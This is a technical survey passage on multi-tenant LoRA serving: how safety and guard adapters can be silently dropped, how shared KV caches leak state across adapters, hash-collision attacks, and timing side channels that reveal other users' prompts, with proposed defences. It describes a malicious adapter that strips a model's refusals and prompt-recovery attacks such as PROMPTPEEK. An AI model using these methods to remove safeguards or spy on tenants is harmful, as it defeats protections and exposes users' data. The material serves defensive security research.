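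If the safety training is in an adapter on the model that answers, silently dropping that adapter removes the training. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the base model has no refusal behaviour and only the adapter makes it refuse harmful requests.

Ordinary use may not reveal the loss. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a safety adapter only on unsafe prompts paired with safe responses, and adds a gate that decides how strongly to apply it. The output of an adapted layer is

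Wh + gΔWh,

where h is the layer's input, ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights, and g is a score that the gate computes from the prompt. For a harmless prompt, g is low and the model behaves much like the base model. If the adapter disappears, the output is Wh for every prompt. A team that tests only harmless prompts would see almost no difference. This adapter also modifies only the query and value matrices, so a server restricted to "o_proj" would have nowhere to apply it.

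The safety training can also be in an adapter that turns the base model into a checker, or guard, for prompts and answers. IBM offers its Granite Guardian safety checkers as full models and as adapters. The *Granite Guardian Library* has four adapters for one small model, granite-4.0-micro, including one that looks for harmful content and jailbreak attempts. *Protect* (2025) trains separate adapters on one Gemma model for toxicity, sexism, data privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). If a server runs the four *Protect* adapters on a shared base, misrouting could make a privacy check run with the toxicity adapter and find nothing wrong.

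The effect of dropping a guard adapter depends on the design. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses one adapter to produce the safety label and another to reconstruct its reasoning on request. Losing the second adapter would affect only the explanation. In *AEGIS* (2024), the adapter is applied to Llama Guard, which is already a safety checker, so dropping it would leave a working guard trained on different categories. If the base is a general-purpose model, dropping the adapter leaves a chatbot with a classification prompt but without the guard's fine-tuning.

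### When the checker is missing

Suppose a service sends every prompt to a checker and blocks the prompt only if the reply is exactly "unsafe". If the guard adapter is missing, the base model might still classify some prompts correctly, but it might also call everything safe, write a paragraph about the prompt, or answer the harmful question. In those last three cases, the service lets the prompt through, and the logs show that the checker ran, returned no error and flagged nothing.

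A working checker can produce the same logs. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the checker catches 90% of those, it has a 41% chance of flagging nothing in a thousand prompts, ignoring false alarms. So on a service with little harmful traffic, an operator could wait a long time before the lack of flags looks suspicious.

The service could catch some of these failures by blocking every prompt unless the checker explicitly returns "safe". This would catch the paragraph and the direct answer, but not a base model that labels every prompt safe. More generally, failing closed depends on an error or an odd reply, and many silent drops produce neither.

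Failing closed also has a drawback, since the whole service goes down whenever the checker does. Some designs put availability first. *Trust The Typical* (2026) builds a guard into vLLM and isolates it so that a failure in the guard doesn't disturb text generation. Unless the service separately stops requests that have no verdict, this design fails open. That may be reasonable for an adapter that only sets the format of an invoice, but with a safety adapter it removes the protection for as long as the fault lasts.

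Some checkers don't need their own adapter. *Any-Depth Alignment* runs a few extra tokens through the answering model and reads its internal state for signs of harmful content. Switching a fine-tuning adapter on or off during this check made almost no difference to detection, apparently because the base model already contains the safety signal. On one Gemma model, attacks were slightly less successful with the adapter off.

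A dropped adapter could still disrupt a checker of this type. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, after LoRA training had changed the model but the probe and its alarm threshold had stayed fixed. False alarms rose further above their target with safety-trained adapters than with a general one, and at one layer the probe also caught more of the harmful prompts. Both changes would follow if the adapters raised the probe's scores. If an operator set the threshold with a safety adapter on and the server later dropped that adapter, the scores might fall and the probe might miss more harmful prompts. The study did not test this reverse case, and it trained each adapter only once.

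There is no known public case of a production service silently dropping a safety adapter, though a dedicated search of issue trackers might find one. The Red Hat bug is the closest known case, but it involved adapters for data generation. There is also no known experiment in which someone removed a guard adapter inside a serving engine and counted how many harmful prompts got through.

### One adapter per request

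A safety adapter can also be dropped even when the server works correctly. vLLM applies one adapter per prompt, and SGLang's interface takes one adapter name for each prompt. Suppose an operator runs a safety adapter by default, and a tenant uploads a billing adapter and selects it by name. The server applies the billing adapter as requested, and the tenant's requests run without the safety adapter.

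*You Snooze, You Lose* describes a conventional remedy of including safety examples in the training data for the tenant's adapter. A single adapter then learns both the tenant's task and the safety behaviour, but whoever trains it needs access to both sets of data. The operator could instead run a guard adapter as a separate request. The tenant's choice of adapter can't displace the guard, but every check takes extra computation.

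Another option is to stack the two adapters by adding both contributions to each layer:

h = Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x.

Stacking adapters is uncommon even where the software supports it. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) studied a production image-generation service in which 20.7% of requests used one adapter and 1.6% used more than one.

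Adding two adapters together is simple, but they can interfere because each was trained without the other. When Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1 at full strength, its score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a maths test, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. At half strength, the scores were 70.5% and 56.1%. Half strength may not suit a safety adapter, though, because it might also weaken the model's refusals, which the study didn't measure.

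A second adapter can remove refusals without harming other abilities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a jailbreak experiment that merged a malicious adapter into models that already had a task adapter. The two adapters modified different layers, so their weights did not overlap. The Qwen model's refusal rate dropped from 98–99% to 9–10%, with a negligible effect on its main task. A normal score on the tenant's task is therefore no evidence that the refusals survived. The malicious adapter was built to remove refusals, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary billing adapter would have a similar effect.

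The operator could also merge the safety adapter permanently into the base model and let tenants add their own adapters on top. No request could then leave it out. But the arithmetic is the same as for stacking, so a tenant's adapter could still counteract it. Tenants would also need to train on the merged model, because an adapter trained on the original weights would run on a slightly different base, and vLLM would accept it without an error.

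## Can cached state from one adapter reach another adapter's request?

A request can run with the right adapter and still get an answer that depends on the wrong one. This happens when the server reuses cached state that was computed from the prompt with a different adapter, then generates text from it with the right adapter's weights. Researchers have reproduced this in caches that several servers share. Inside a single vLLM server, the cache key normally prevents it.

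### How the local cache keeps adapters apart

Written as a formula, the cache key that vLLM gives block i is

kᵢ = H(kᵢ₋₁, tokensᵢ, extrasᵢ),

where H is the hash function. Besides the adapter's ID and the salt, the extras include a hash of any image in the block.

Suppose two tenants send the same 32 tokens of instructions, one to a billing adapter with ID 1 and the other to a legal adapter with ID 2. With blocks of 16 tokens, each prompt fills two blocks. The first blocks contain the same tokens, but their cache keys differ because each key includes the adapter ID. The second blocks' keys also differ because each includes both the adapter ID and the previous block's key. The server therefore can't reuse the billing request's cached state for the legal request and must compute that state separately.

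This protection fails if two adapters share an ID. A similar problem could arise when an operator reloads corrected weights under an ID already in use. Blocks from the old weights would keep their cache keys, and new requests would match them unless the engine cleared the cache or changed the ID. Both cases are inferences from the design of the key, and there is no known report of either from a real service.

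Models that accept images need further caches. The engine first prepares the pixels without the adapter, then runs them through an encoder that an adapter can modify. An earlier change to vLLM added the adapter to each image's identifier so that one adapter's encoder results could not be used for another, but this left the cache of prepared images unusable with adapters that modify the encoder. prashanth058 (2026), in *[Fix] Enable mm_processor_cache with vision LoRA*, separated the two caches. All adapters now share the prepared images but keep separate encoder results.

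An automated reviewer warned that the change built the adapter's prefix with Python's built-in hash function, which can return different values in different processes. Two workers might then compute different identifiers for the same adapter. This would waste work but would not mix adapters.

Routers can use block hashes too. The router in NVIDIA's Dynamo includes the adapter's identity in the hashes it uses to estimate which worker already holds a prompt's opening. This affects which worker receives a request, but the cached state that the request reuses still depends on that worker's own cache key.

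### Hash collisions

Because hashes are short, two different blocks can in principle have the same hash. The engine would then reuse state computed from different text, and possibly with another adapter.

vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which returns 64 bits. Accidental collisions are extremely unlikely at that length: among ten million blocks, the chance that any two share a value is about 3 in a million. But the function isn't cryptographic, meaning that its designers did not try to stop people from deliberately constructing inputs that collide. russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, pointed out that Python 3.12 had made this more feasible, because the hash of None, Python's empty value, had become a predictable constant. vLLM's first block has no predecessor, so None had stood in for the previous key. The public catalogue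 of software vulnerabilities lists the weakness as CVE-2025-25183. russellb's fix made collisions harder to arrange, but vLLM continued to use the built-in function.

*Cache Me, Catch You*, which Wu, Ying and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, showed that such attacks were practical. In their test, vLLM reused a colliding cache entry every time, and the entry changed the model's later answers. They judged five of the seven surveyed engines with prefix caches vulnerable to such collisions. The exceptions were TensorRT-LLM and SGLang; SGLang finds matching prompts in a tree of tokens instead of comparing hashes. The developers of six affected projects acknowledged the findings, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix adopted fixes.

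Their attacks used colliding prompts and images, not adapters. One of the image attacks did not need a weak hash. vLLM computed an image's key from its raw pixel values but left out its dimensions and colour palette, so two visibly different images could have the same key. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a better hash function along with design rules requiring that inputs with the same encoded form be equivalent and that different tenants get different keys.

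In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a developer warned that collisions could leak context data and proposed replacing the built-in hash function with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. The change added less than 7 milliseconds when hashing 50,000 tokens. On an Apple laptop chip, SHA-256 took 3.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.83 for the built-in function, and on an Intel server chip it took 7.78, compared with 1.53. SHA-256 has been vLLM's default since version 0.11. Operators can still choose a faster non-cryptographic hash, though vLLM's documentation warns that this could leak private information between tenants.

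### When several servers share a cache

Even a perfect hash can distinguish requests only by the information in its input, and a second cache may use less information than the first. Large services often add a shared cache tier outside the serving process, so that one worker can load state that another has computed. According to the *Overview* of LMCache, an open-source program for this, one LMCache server can serve several vLLM instances from a machine's ordinary memory and keep more state in persistent storage. That state can remain after the worker that wrote it has exited.

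vLLM reaches the shared tier through a connector, a piece of code that builds a separate cache key. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, a September 2026 study, showed that this second key can leave out the adapter. Suppose one worker reads a prompt with adapter A and saves the resulting state. A second worker receives the same prompt for adapter B and finds nothing in its local cache, so it passes the tokens to its connector. The connector builds a key from the tokens and some basic facts about the model, finds the entry from A and loads it. The worker then generates its answer with B's weights and A's version of the prompt. No component returns an error, and no one has to attack the system.

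Song and colleagues examined the source code of three connectors: LMCache's, vLLM's own filesystem store, and vLLM's integration with Mooncake, another shared cache. Each receives the tokens, the model's name, the number format of the cached state, and details of how the model is split across GPUs, but not the adapter, the cache salt, or the weights' version or precision. LMCache accepted an optional tag, but only through a channel outside the engine's standard request record. Operators following one deployment guide had to change the store's namespace whenever they changed weights, quantisation or adapters, which would be unnecessary if the cache key already covered them.

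Song and colleagues confirmed the problem in running systems for LMCache and the filesystem store. For Mooncake, their evidence comes only from the source code. They argue that the gap follows from the general design, because three independently developed connectors all look up state by its text. This lookup method also lets any worker reuse the state.

### How much the wrong state changes an answer

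The runtime experiments used vLLM 0.9.2 and two releases of SGLang, with 12 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a typical test, one process filled the shared store under one configuration. A second process sent the same tokens under another configuration, and an engine counter showed how many tokens it had loaded from the store. Song and colleagues compared the second process's answers with those it gave when the store was off.

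With an English and a French adapter, all 30 prompts loaded the other adapter's state, and 25 of the outputs changed. To measure the harm, Song and colleagues trained one adapter to label film reviews as positive or negative and another to give the opposite label. On 100 short reviews, the reversed adapter followed its own training 94% of the time with the store off, but only 64% when it used state from the standard adapter. Thirty-two answers changed from right to wrong, and two from wrong to right. On 200 longer reviews, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%, and 28.5% of the answers switched to the other adapter's labeling rule.

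A related experiment varied how much of the cached prompt came from the other configuration. Accuracy was 0.92 when none of it did. It fell to 0.76 when the first 33 tokens came from the other configuration, and stayed about the same as that number increased to all 220.

Two adapters with opposite labels are close to a worst case, so these figures don't predict the harm from an ordinary pair. When a base model's cached state reached its instruction-tuned version, 18 of 20 prompts reused it, but accuracy was 0.94 with or without reuse. On school maths problems, a mix-up between two versions of the weights affected 96% of questions, and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop that was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues found harm only where the two versions disagreed about something the cached part of the prompt determined.

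Adapters are one of five differences that the study tested.

| Difference between the requests | Does the shared key include it? | Result when state crossed over |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Not in the vLLM connectors; partly in SGLang 0.5.20 | Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64 with opposed adapters |
| Precision of the weights | Not in either | Most outputs changed, with no significant loss of accuracy |
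| Version of the weights | Not in either | Accuracy fell by 14.3 points on the smallest model and 1.4 on the largest, the latter not significant |
| Format of the cached state | In LMCache's key; not in SGLang 0.5.20 | Reasoning accuracy fell to zero, or the load never finished |
| Cache salt | Not in the vLLM connectors; in SGLang 0.5.20 | An observer could identify another user's prompt from timing |

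Reusing state from the wrong adapter leaves the answer fluent, so it would probably be harder to notice than a wrong storage format, which ruins the answer. Tests with short prompts would also miss it, because the connector stores state in fixed-size chunks and shares nothing until a prompt fills one. A chunk was 128 tokens in the vLLM experiments, and many production prompts begin with instructions several hundred tokens long, so real requests could share state even if a one-line test prompt did not.

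The study tested sentiment, information extraction and reasoning, so its results don't show how reusing cached state affects refusals. A safety adapter could in principle process a dangerous request using cached state from an adapter without safety training. But the two requests would have to begin with the same long text, and a guard that puts its own instructions before the user's prompt would share little or no opening text with an ordinary chat request.

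### A partial fix in SGLang

SGLang 0.5.20 adds a handle for each adapter to the shared key. The handle depends on the adapter's name and file path if the adapter loads when the server starts, and is a new random value each time if it loads later. In a test of two opposed adapters on 200 reviews, the second adapter loaded no cached state from the first and scored 0.920, the same as with the store off.

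But the handle doesn't depend on the adapter's weights. When Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights but kept its name and path, the key did not change. A worker with the new weights loaded cached state computed with the old weights for all 5,376 tokens of the prompt, and its output differed from the correct one. Operators routinely update adapters this way, so an update can load successfully while customers still get answers that depend partly on the previous version.

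The handle can also separate requests that could safely share state. If two workers load identical adapters from different paths, or load the same adapter at runtime, their handles differ and neither can reuse the other's cached state. This is safe, but the workers lose the benefit of the shared tier.

### The lost salt

Within one engine, the cache salt stops two tenants who use the same adapter from using response times to work out each other's prompts, even when sharing their cached state would not change either answer.

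The three vLLM connectors drop the salt. In experiments with all seven model families, a salted request left its state in the shared store, and a worker on one GPU then supplied that state to a request with the wrong salt or none. An observer on a different engine instance could then time its own requests to test a list of candidate prompts. It identified the victim's prompt every time with up to ten candidates and 93% of the time with 100, compared with 1% for a random guess among 100.

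The observer needs the right prompt on its list, so the attack can't reconstruct arbitrary text. It suits prompts that vary in only a few places, such as a standard form with one of a hundred diagnoses filled in. Heavy load on the shared store also hid the timing difference. SGLang 0.5.20 kept salted requests apart in both its local and shared caches, whereas the older 0.5.8.post1 reused 1,024 tokens between them.

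### How often would this happen?

Song and colleagues tested how often requests load the wrong cached state using two groups of workers rather than adapters. Both groups ran the same model, one with bfloat16 weights and the other with the more compact fp8, and they shared eight sets of instructions. When one group first filled the store with every prompt and the other then sent the same prompts, 167 of 200 requests (83.5%) loaded state from the wrong group. When each group had a worker whose local cache was already warm, only 3 of 200 (1.5%) did. The experimenters designed these two situations as bounds and had no production records to show where a real service falls between them.

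In a run of 600 requests on four workers, 10% of requests loaded the wrong state when the load was spread evenly, but almost none did when each conversation's requests went to the same worker. With even spreading, the rate rose from 3% with 8 different prompt openings to 16% with 128, because more of the openings did not fit in the workers' local caches. A newly started worker has an empty local cache, so it consults the shared store for everything. In one test, such a worker joined partway through an update of the model's weights. All 100 of its requests received state from the old version, and its accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.92 after the fix.

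These percentages could be too low or too high for adapters. Routers such as Ray's tend to send requests to workers that already hold the adapter, which should reduce loads from the shared store. But one worker can run many adapters, and its local cache keeps each adapter's state separate. The first request for each adapter would therefore miss the local cache and go to the shared store, even if the worker had already read the same instructions for another tenant. If the worker then cached the loaded state locally under the new adapter's key, later requests would reuse it without going back to the store. The study's count of loads from the store would leave out those later requests. No known study has measured this.

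### Two rules for a safe key

Song and colleagues propose two rules for any shared key. Let x be the tokens of a prompt and c₁ and c₂ two configurations, each of which specifies the adapter, the salt and the other settings. The first rule concerns correctness. If the configurations produce different cached state, they must have different keys:

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

The second rule requires Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂) whenever c₁ and c₂ are not allowed to share, even if their cached state is identical. Including the adapter's identity in the key satisfies the first rule and including a salt satisfies the second, so the key needs both. In an experiment, requests with different salts still shared 672 tokens when the key included only the adapter, and requests with different adapters still shared 640 when it included only the salt. With both in the key, they shared none.

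Besides adding an adapter ID to the hash, following the rules requires the adapter's identity to be the same on every worker, which independently assigned IDs don't guarantee. vLLM uses the key in both the scheduler, which looks for stored state before processing a prompt, and the worker, which saves new state afterwards, so both need the adapter's identity. If only the scheduler includes it, the scheduler looks for keys that the worker never writes, and all reuse stops without an error.

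Song and colleagues solve the identity problem in SGLang with an adapter fingerprint, which is a hash of the name, number format, shape and contents of every matrix in the adapter, along with the settings that affect its behaviour. Replaced weights therefore get a new key, while identical copies in different folders share one. In the experiments, the fingerprint corrected the failure that occurred with SGLang's own handle after an in-place update, and it restored sharing between identical adapters.

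Their vLLM version is weaker because it identifies an adapter by name. This separates a billing adapter from a legal one on every worker, but presumably not two versions of the billing adapter that share a name, so an operator would still need to name each version differently.

The software also has to keep the fields distinct when it combines them. If it joined the adapter's name directly to the salt, adapter "legal1" with salt "2" would produce the same text as adapter "legal" with salt "12". Song and colleagues avoid this by recording the length of each field before its contents. They then hash the result and add it to the key that each connector already uses.

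### Testing for missing information

The same study includes a test for cache keys, which it calls the differential omission test. The tester changes one setting, keeps the tokens and all other settings fixed, and compares the cached state and the key before and after. If the state changes but the key doesn't, the key omits a setting that affects the state. To check permissions, the tester looks for two configurations that have the same key but aren't allowed to share cached state.

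On a small Qwen model, the test found all five known omissions in a key made only from tokens. It also found the one omission that Song and colleagues had deliberately introduced into their improved key, a number that controls how the model represents word positions. In a running SGLang server, removing the adapter from the improved key caused 42 of 43 stored pages to have the same key but different contents. Putting the adapter back reduced that count to zero.

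The test can only find omissions among the settings that someone thinks to vary. For adapters, the test should include a change of weights under the same name, because a test that compares only differently named adapters would have passed SGLang's incomplete fix.

### What the fix costs

Song and colleagues found that the longer key caused no measurable slowdown when a request reused cached state. With it, the median wait for the first token was 0.30 milliseconds shorter on vLLM, and the mean wait was 0.34 milliseconds longer on SGLang. Neither difference is meaningful, because repeated runs of the same test varied by about 3 milliseconds. Computing a request's part of the key took 12.7 microseconds.

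Fingerprinting a 40 MB adapter took 1.06 seconds the first time and 0.06 seconds when the file was already in memory. At the first-time rate, the median 160 MiB adapter in Kliukovkin's census would take a little over 4 seconds. Fingerprinting happens once per load, so the delay matters most to a service that constantly loads adapters it hasn't used recently.

The main drawback is the extra storage, because each configuration needs its own copy of the state. For twelve prompt openings on vLLM, the store grew from 214 MB with one configuration to 856 MB with four. When the copies no longer fitted in a fixed space, the time to the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds, and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. A service with a hundred adapters and one common set of instructions could need a hundred copies of the state for those instructions.

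### Have newer releases changed the key?

vLLM 0.9.2 was already an old release when the study appeared, and LMCache has since changed. According to Song and colleagues, its developers closed an earlier request for adapter-aware keys as not planned. But by late November 2026, LMCache's *Configuration Reference* described a server that includes certain request tags in the identity of its cache entries, and listed LoRA adapters as one use of those tags in the vLLM connector. The connector sends the tags with both lookups and stores, which avoids the mismatch between scheduler and worker.

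The newer design should therefore stop two differently named adapters from sharing state, though there is no known published test of it comparable to Song and colleagues'. The reference doesn't specify whether the adapter's tag comes from its name or its contents. If it comes from the name, replacing an adapter's weights while keeping its name would still be unsafe. An operator could address this by adding its own tag with the adapter's version. A trusted gateway would need to set that tag, because a tenant who could choose its own tags might be able to choose another tenant's.

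Upgrading LMCache may not be enough to get the new behaviour. vLLM includes its own copy of the connector, and LMCache warns that vLLM may silently use this copy even if it is older than the LMCache server. Since vLLM 0.20.0, operators can select LMCache's connector by naming it explicitly in the configuration, but earlier releases don't have this option. This documentation doesn't cover vLLM's filesystem and Mooncake connectors, which may still have the original gap.

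*Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* (Cao, 2026) describes a version of LMCache in which the salt both separates cache entries and selects a key for encrypting them in persistent storage. If a worker tries to read an entry with the wrong encryption key, an integrity check fails and the worker recomputes the state. This adds a second barrier between tenants with different salts, but not between adapters that share a salt.

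The encryption protects the service's storage from outsiders rather than one tenant from another. Cao acknowledges that the state remains unencrypted in ordinary memory and on the GPU. The salt and a hash of the content also stay visible in each stored object's name, so someone who can list the objects can see which tenant stored what and whether two tenants stored the same text. Cao also notes that all the encryption keys come from one master key by default, so anyone with that key can derive every tenant's key.

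### Sharing state between adapters on purpose

Keeping a separate cache for each adapter is wasteful when one application uses several adapters on the same long conversation. A document assistant might answer a question with the base model, then use one adapter to check the answer and another to estimate its certainty. With ordinary LoRA, the model must process the whole conversation again at every switch.

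Activated LoRA avoids this because its adapters stay off until a trigger sequence appears in the prompt. The keys before and after that point are

K_before = X_before W and K_after = X_after (W + Δ),

where X is the input to the layer, W is the base model's key matrix and Δ is the adapter's change. The values follow the same pattern. Each token can only draw on earlier tokens, so nothing after the trigger can affect the state before it. Up to the trigger, the base model and every activated adapter compute exactly the same state, and any of them can reuse it without changing the result.

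In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) modified vLLM so that activated adapters can reuse the base model's cache. vLLM normally leaves the adapter field of the cache key empty only for the base model. The modified version also leaves it empty for activated adapters until the trigger, then includes the adapter ID. Generating 16 tokens was up to 58 times faster than with ordinary adapters, and the gains grew with conversation length and model size.

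The shorter key satisfies the first of Song and colleagues' rules because the shared state is identical. The shorter key would be wrong for an ordinary adapter, so activated adapters need special training. They also need a higher rank than ordinary adapters and can be slightly less accurate on complex tasks. Tenants who are not allowed to share state still need different salts.

Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, share state between ordinary adapters and accept a small error. Their system is for a group of agents with different roles, such as planning, using tools and checking the answer, that all read the same growing record of a task. The adapters change the queries and values but not the matrix for keys. For agent i, the cached values in a layer are

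Vᵢ = Xᵢ W + Xᵢ Aᵢ Bᵢ,

in the order of multiplication that Jeon and colleagues use. The first term comes from the base model's weights and the second from the adapter. LRAgent stores the first term once for all the agents. For each agent, it stores only XᵢAᵢ, which has just r numbers per token, and multiplies it by Bᵢ when needed. With N agents and d numbers in each full value, this takes about 1/N + r/d of the memory of separate caches. For three agents, rank 16 and 1,024 numbers per value, that is about 35%.

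The result is approximate because the inputs Xᵢ differ slightly between agents once the adapters have changed the outputs of earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues measured the difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average similarity between agents was 0.973 for the first term, 0.054 for the adapter term and 0.958 for their sum. The keys had a similarity above 0.98, so LRAgent shares them completely.

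Jeon and colleagues found that sharing the entire cache between agents can noticeably reduce accuracy, despite the similarity of 0.958, because the small adapter term contains what distinguishes one agent from another and the errors build up as the agents take turns. By keeping that term separate, LRAgent stayed close to the accuracy of separate caches on question-answering tests. A faster variant also trains the adapters to use the same A, so one agent can reuse another's XA and skip most of the work of reading the shared text.

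The agents in LRAgent belong to one application and are meant to see the same text. The system's developers can measure the accuracy loss on their own tasks and decide whether the savings justify it. In the failures Song and colleagues studied, the customer who received another adapter's state could not make that choice.

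## What can one tenant learn about another, or do to its service?

A tenant on a shared server can learn something about other tenants, or slow them down, even when every request gets the right adapter and cached state. The best-studied leak comes from the prefix cache. By timing the reply to a guessed prompt, a tenant can work out whether someone else recently sent the same text.

### What a fast reply reveals

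The useful measurement is the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured it on vLLM 0.26.0 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an A100 GPU. For a prompt with a 2,119-token opening, the first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to compute everything, and after 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache.

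What a tenant can learn this way depends on how much of the text it can already guess. vLLM reuses state in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess speeds up the reply only if all 16 tokens are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks, which rules out recovering free text by trial and error. But many business prompts come from a template in which only one field varies, such as an account number. Addagada points out that an eight-digit number has only 10⁸ possible values and that checking one number takes a single request. If the reply is faster, the attacker learns that someone recently asked about that account, without recovering anyone's prompt.

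SGLang's cache matches prompts token by token, so an attacker can detect even a partly correct guess. PROMPTPEEK, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reconstructed other users' prompts one token at a time. According to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, it relied on a scheduling rule that serves the waiting request with the longest cached opening first. The reply to a correct guess therefore arrived ahead of its place in the queue, and the attacker could check the order of replies instead of measuring milliseconds. Addagada gives PROMPTPEEK's success rate on SGLang as 99–100%, but describes the attack as a way to recognise prompts from a known list, which is easier than reconstructing them.

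PROMPTPEEK's developers also tested the attack with up to 1,000 simultaneous users. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, reports that the attack recovered about the same amount of text with up to roughly 200 users. Beyond that it recovered less, because the server was short of memory and evicted the victims' text sooner.

Prompts often contain information worth stealing. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) ran an automated detector over three public datasets of chat prompts and found personal information in 19–27% of the prompts.

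### Does the signal survive on a busy server?

Pennas and colleagues found that the timing gap between cache hits and misses grows with the length of the cached opening and the size of the model. The gap was smaller on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, and negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It also shrank as requests arrived faster, until hits and misses were nearly impossible to tell apart because requests spent more time in the queue than the cache saved.

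Abu Bakar saw a similar loss on a live vLLM server with a model of 8 billion parameters. He measured the signal as the difference between average hit and miss times, divided by their spread. The signal was 0.78 with only real users' traffic and fell to 0.21 when two artificial clients began sending requests continuously. Adding more clients caused no further drop that the tests could detect. The cached request was the faster of a pair 79% of the time before the artificial load and 63% of the time with two clients, compared with 50% for guessing. A vLLM setup spread over two machines showed the same pattern, but two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

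Abu Bakar doesn't treat this contention as a defence. An attacker who took the majority answer from nine independent tests, each right 63% of the time, would be right about 80% of the time. But the tests would be hard to keep independent, because the first one puts the guessed text in the cache.

Both studies timed the guess itself. Sun and Xiao found that a cache hit also speeds up the requests queued behind it. Engines such as vLLM work through their queue in steps, each with a fixed budget of tokens, and start a new step as soon as the last one ends. A request that hits the cache uses less of the budget, so the engine reaches the requests behind it sooner. After a 1,024-token hit on an otherwise idle server, each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore tell whether a guess hit the cache by timing its own unrelated requests, even if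 the provider disguises the timing of the guess.

Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's success by its advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. Random answers score 0 and a perfect test scores 1. They replayed a production trace on one vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At up to half the server's capacity, a single guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Timing the guess itself gave at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. The earlier results therefore show that one way of reading the cache fails under load, but they don't show that a busy server is safe.

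In one test, a victim asked questions about 48 Wikipedia articles through software that retrieved relevant passages and added them to the prompt. The attacker knew when each question arrived and had to pick which of four passages the software had retrieved first. The attacker guessed correctly 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

At three-quarters of capacity, the method's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already evicted the victim's text. On a GPU where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. The test is most reliable when no other request enters the queue during a short window, about 76 milliseconds in one setting. If only one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao's error bounds guarantee only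 a 14% chance that a positive answer is right. They did not measure any commercial service, whose step budget and routing they don't know.

### What the defences protect and what they cost

The main choice is whether to separate tenants' caches or to keep one cache and disguise its effects.

| Defence | What another tenant can still learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each tenant | Nothing from cache hits, if every cache respects the separation | Tenants never reuse each other's work |
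| Separation only after a common template | Which templates are in use | Some lost reuse |
| Sharing until a second tenant reuses the text | Whether its first guess was right | Some lost reuse for later tenants |
| Random delay on every reply | Most hits, unless the delays are very long | Slower replies for everyone |
| Delay only on text that someone seems to be probing | The result of early guesses, and perhaps more | Slower replies on that text |
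| Timing that hides every effect of a hit | Nothing, under strict assumptions | Tenants get no speed-up, and the server has to pause |

Commercial providers separate caches, but at different levels. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates them by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Google's Vertex AI by project. vLLM shares its cache by default. Its developers added the optional cache salt after the timing leak was disclosed as CVE-2025-46570.

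A salt protects a tenant only from users with a different salt. Sun and Xiao note that resellers and applications often serve many end users through a single account, so those users may still share a cache. The salt must also reach every cache, and it did not reach the shared cache tiers that Song and colleagues tested. Salting also prevents cache reuse between tenants with different salts, and the amount lost depends on how much their prompts have in common. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of prefix reuse was between different users.

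Addagada suggests keeping some of that reuse by applying the salt only from the point where prompts diverge. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. A 1,500-token template keeps an estimated 63% of the benefit. Addagada extrapolated these figures from the A100 measurements and tested the salting defence only in simulation.

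CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built, records which user created each cached block. When a second user's prompt reuses a block, the system allows that first reuse but flags the block. After that, other users who reach the flagged block can't reuse any later blocks they don't own. Compared with separate caches, this gave up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency.

CacheSolidarity by design doesn't protect a secret in the first block or stop an attacker whose first guess is right. Pennas and colleagues estimate that the first case affects at most 1.35% of prompts in any of their four datasets, and the second 3.24% on average. Sun and Xiao could detect that first cache reuse with an advantage of 0.98. They also found that the flags revealed what other users had sent, because a flag changes how much of a later prompt the server reuses.

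CacheSolidarity includes a switch that turns protection off when hits and misses take similar times, to avoid needless overhead. Sun and Xiao's results suggest this is risky, because a guess's own timing can seem uninformative while the requests behind it still reveal the hit. They did not test the switch, which is missing from the public code, and kept protection on throughout.

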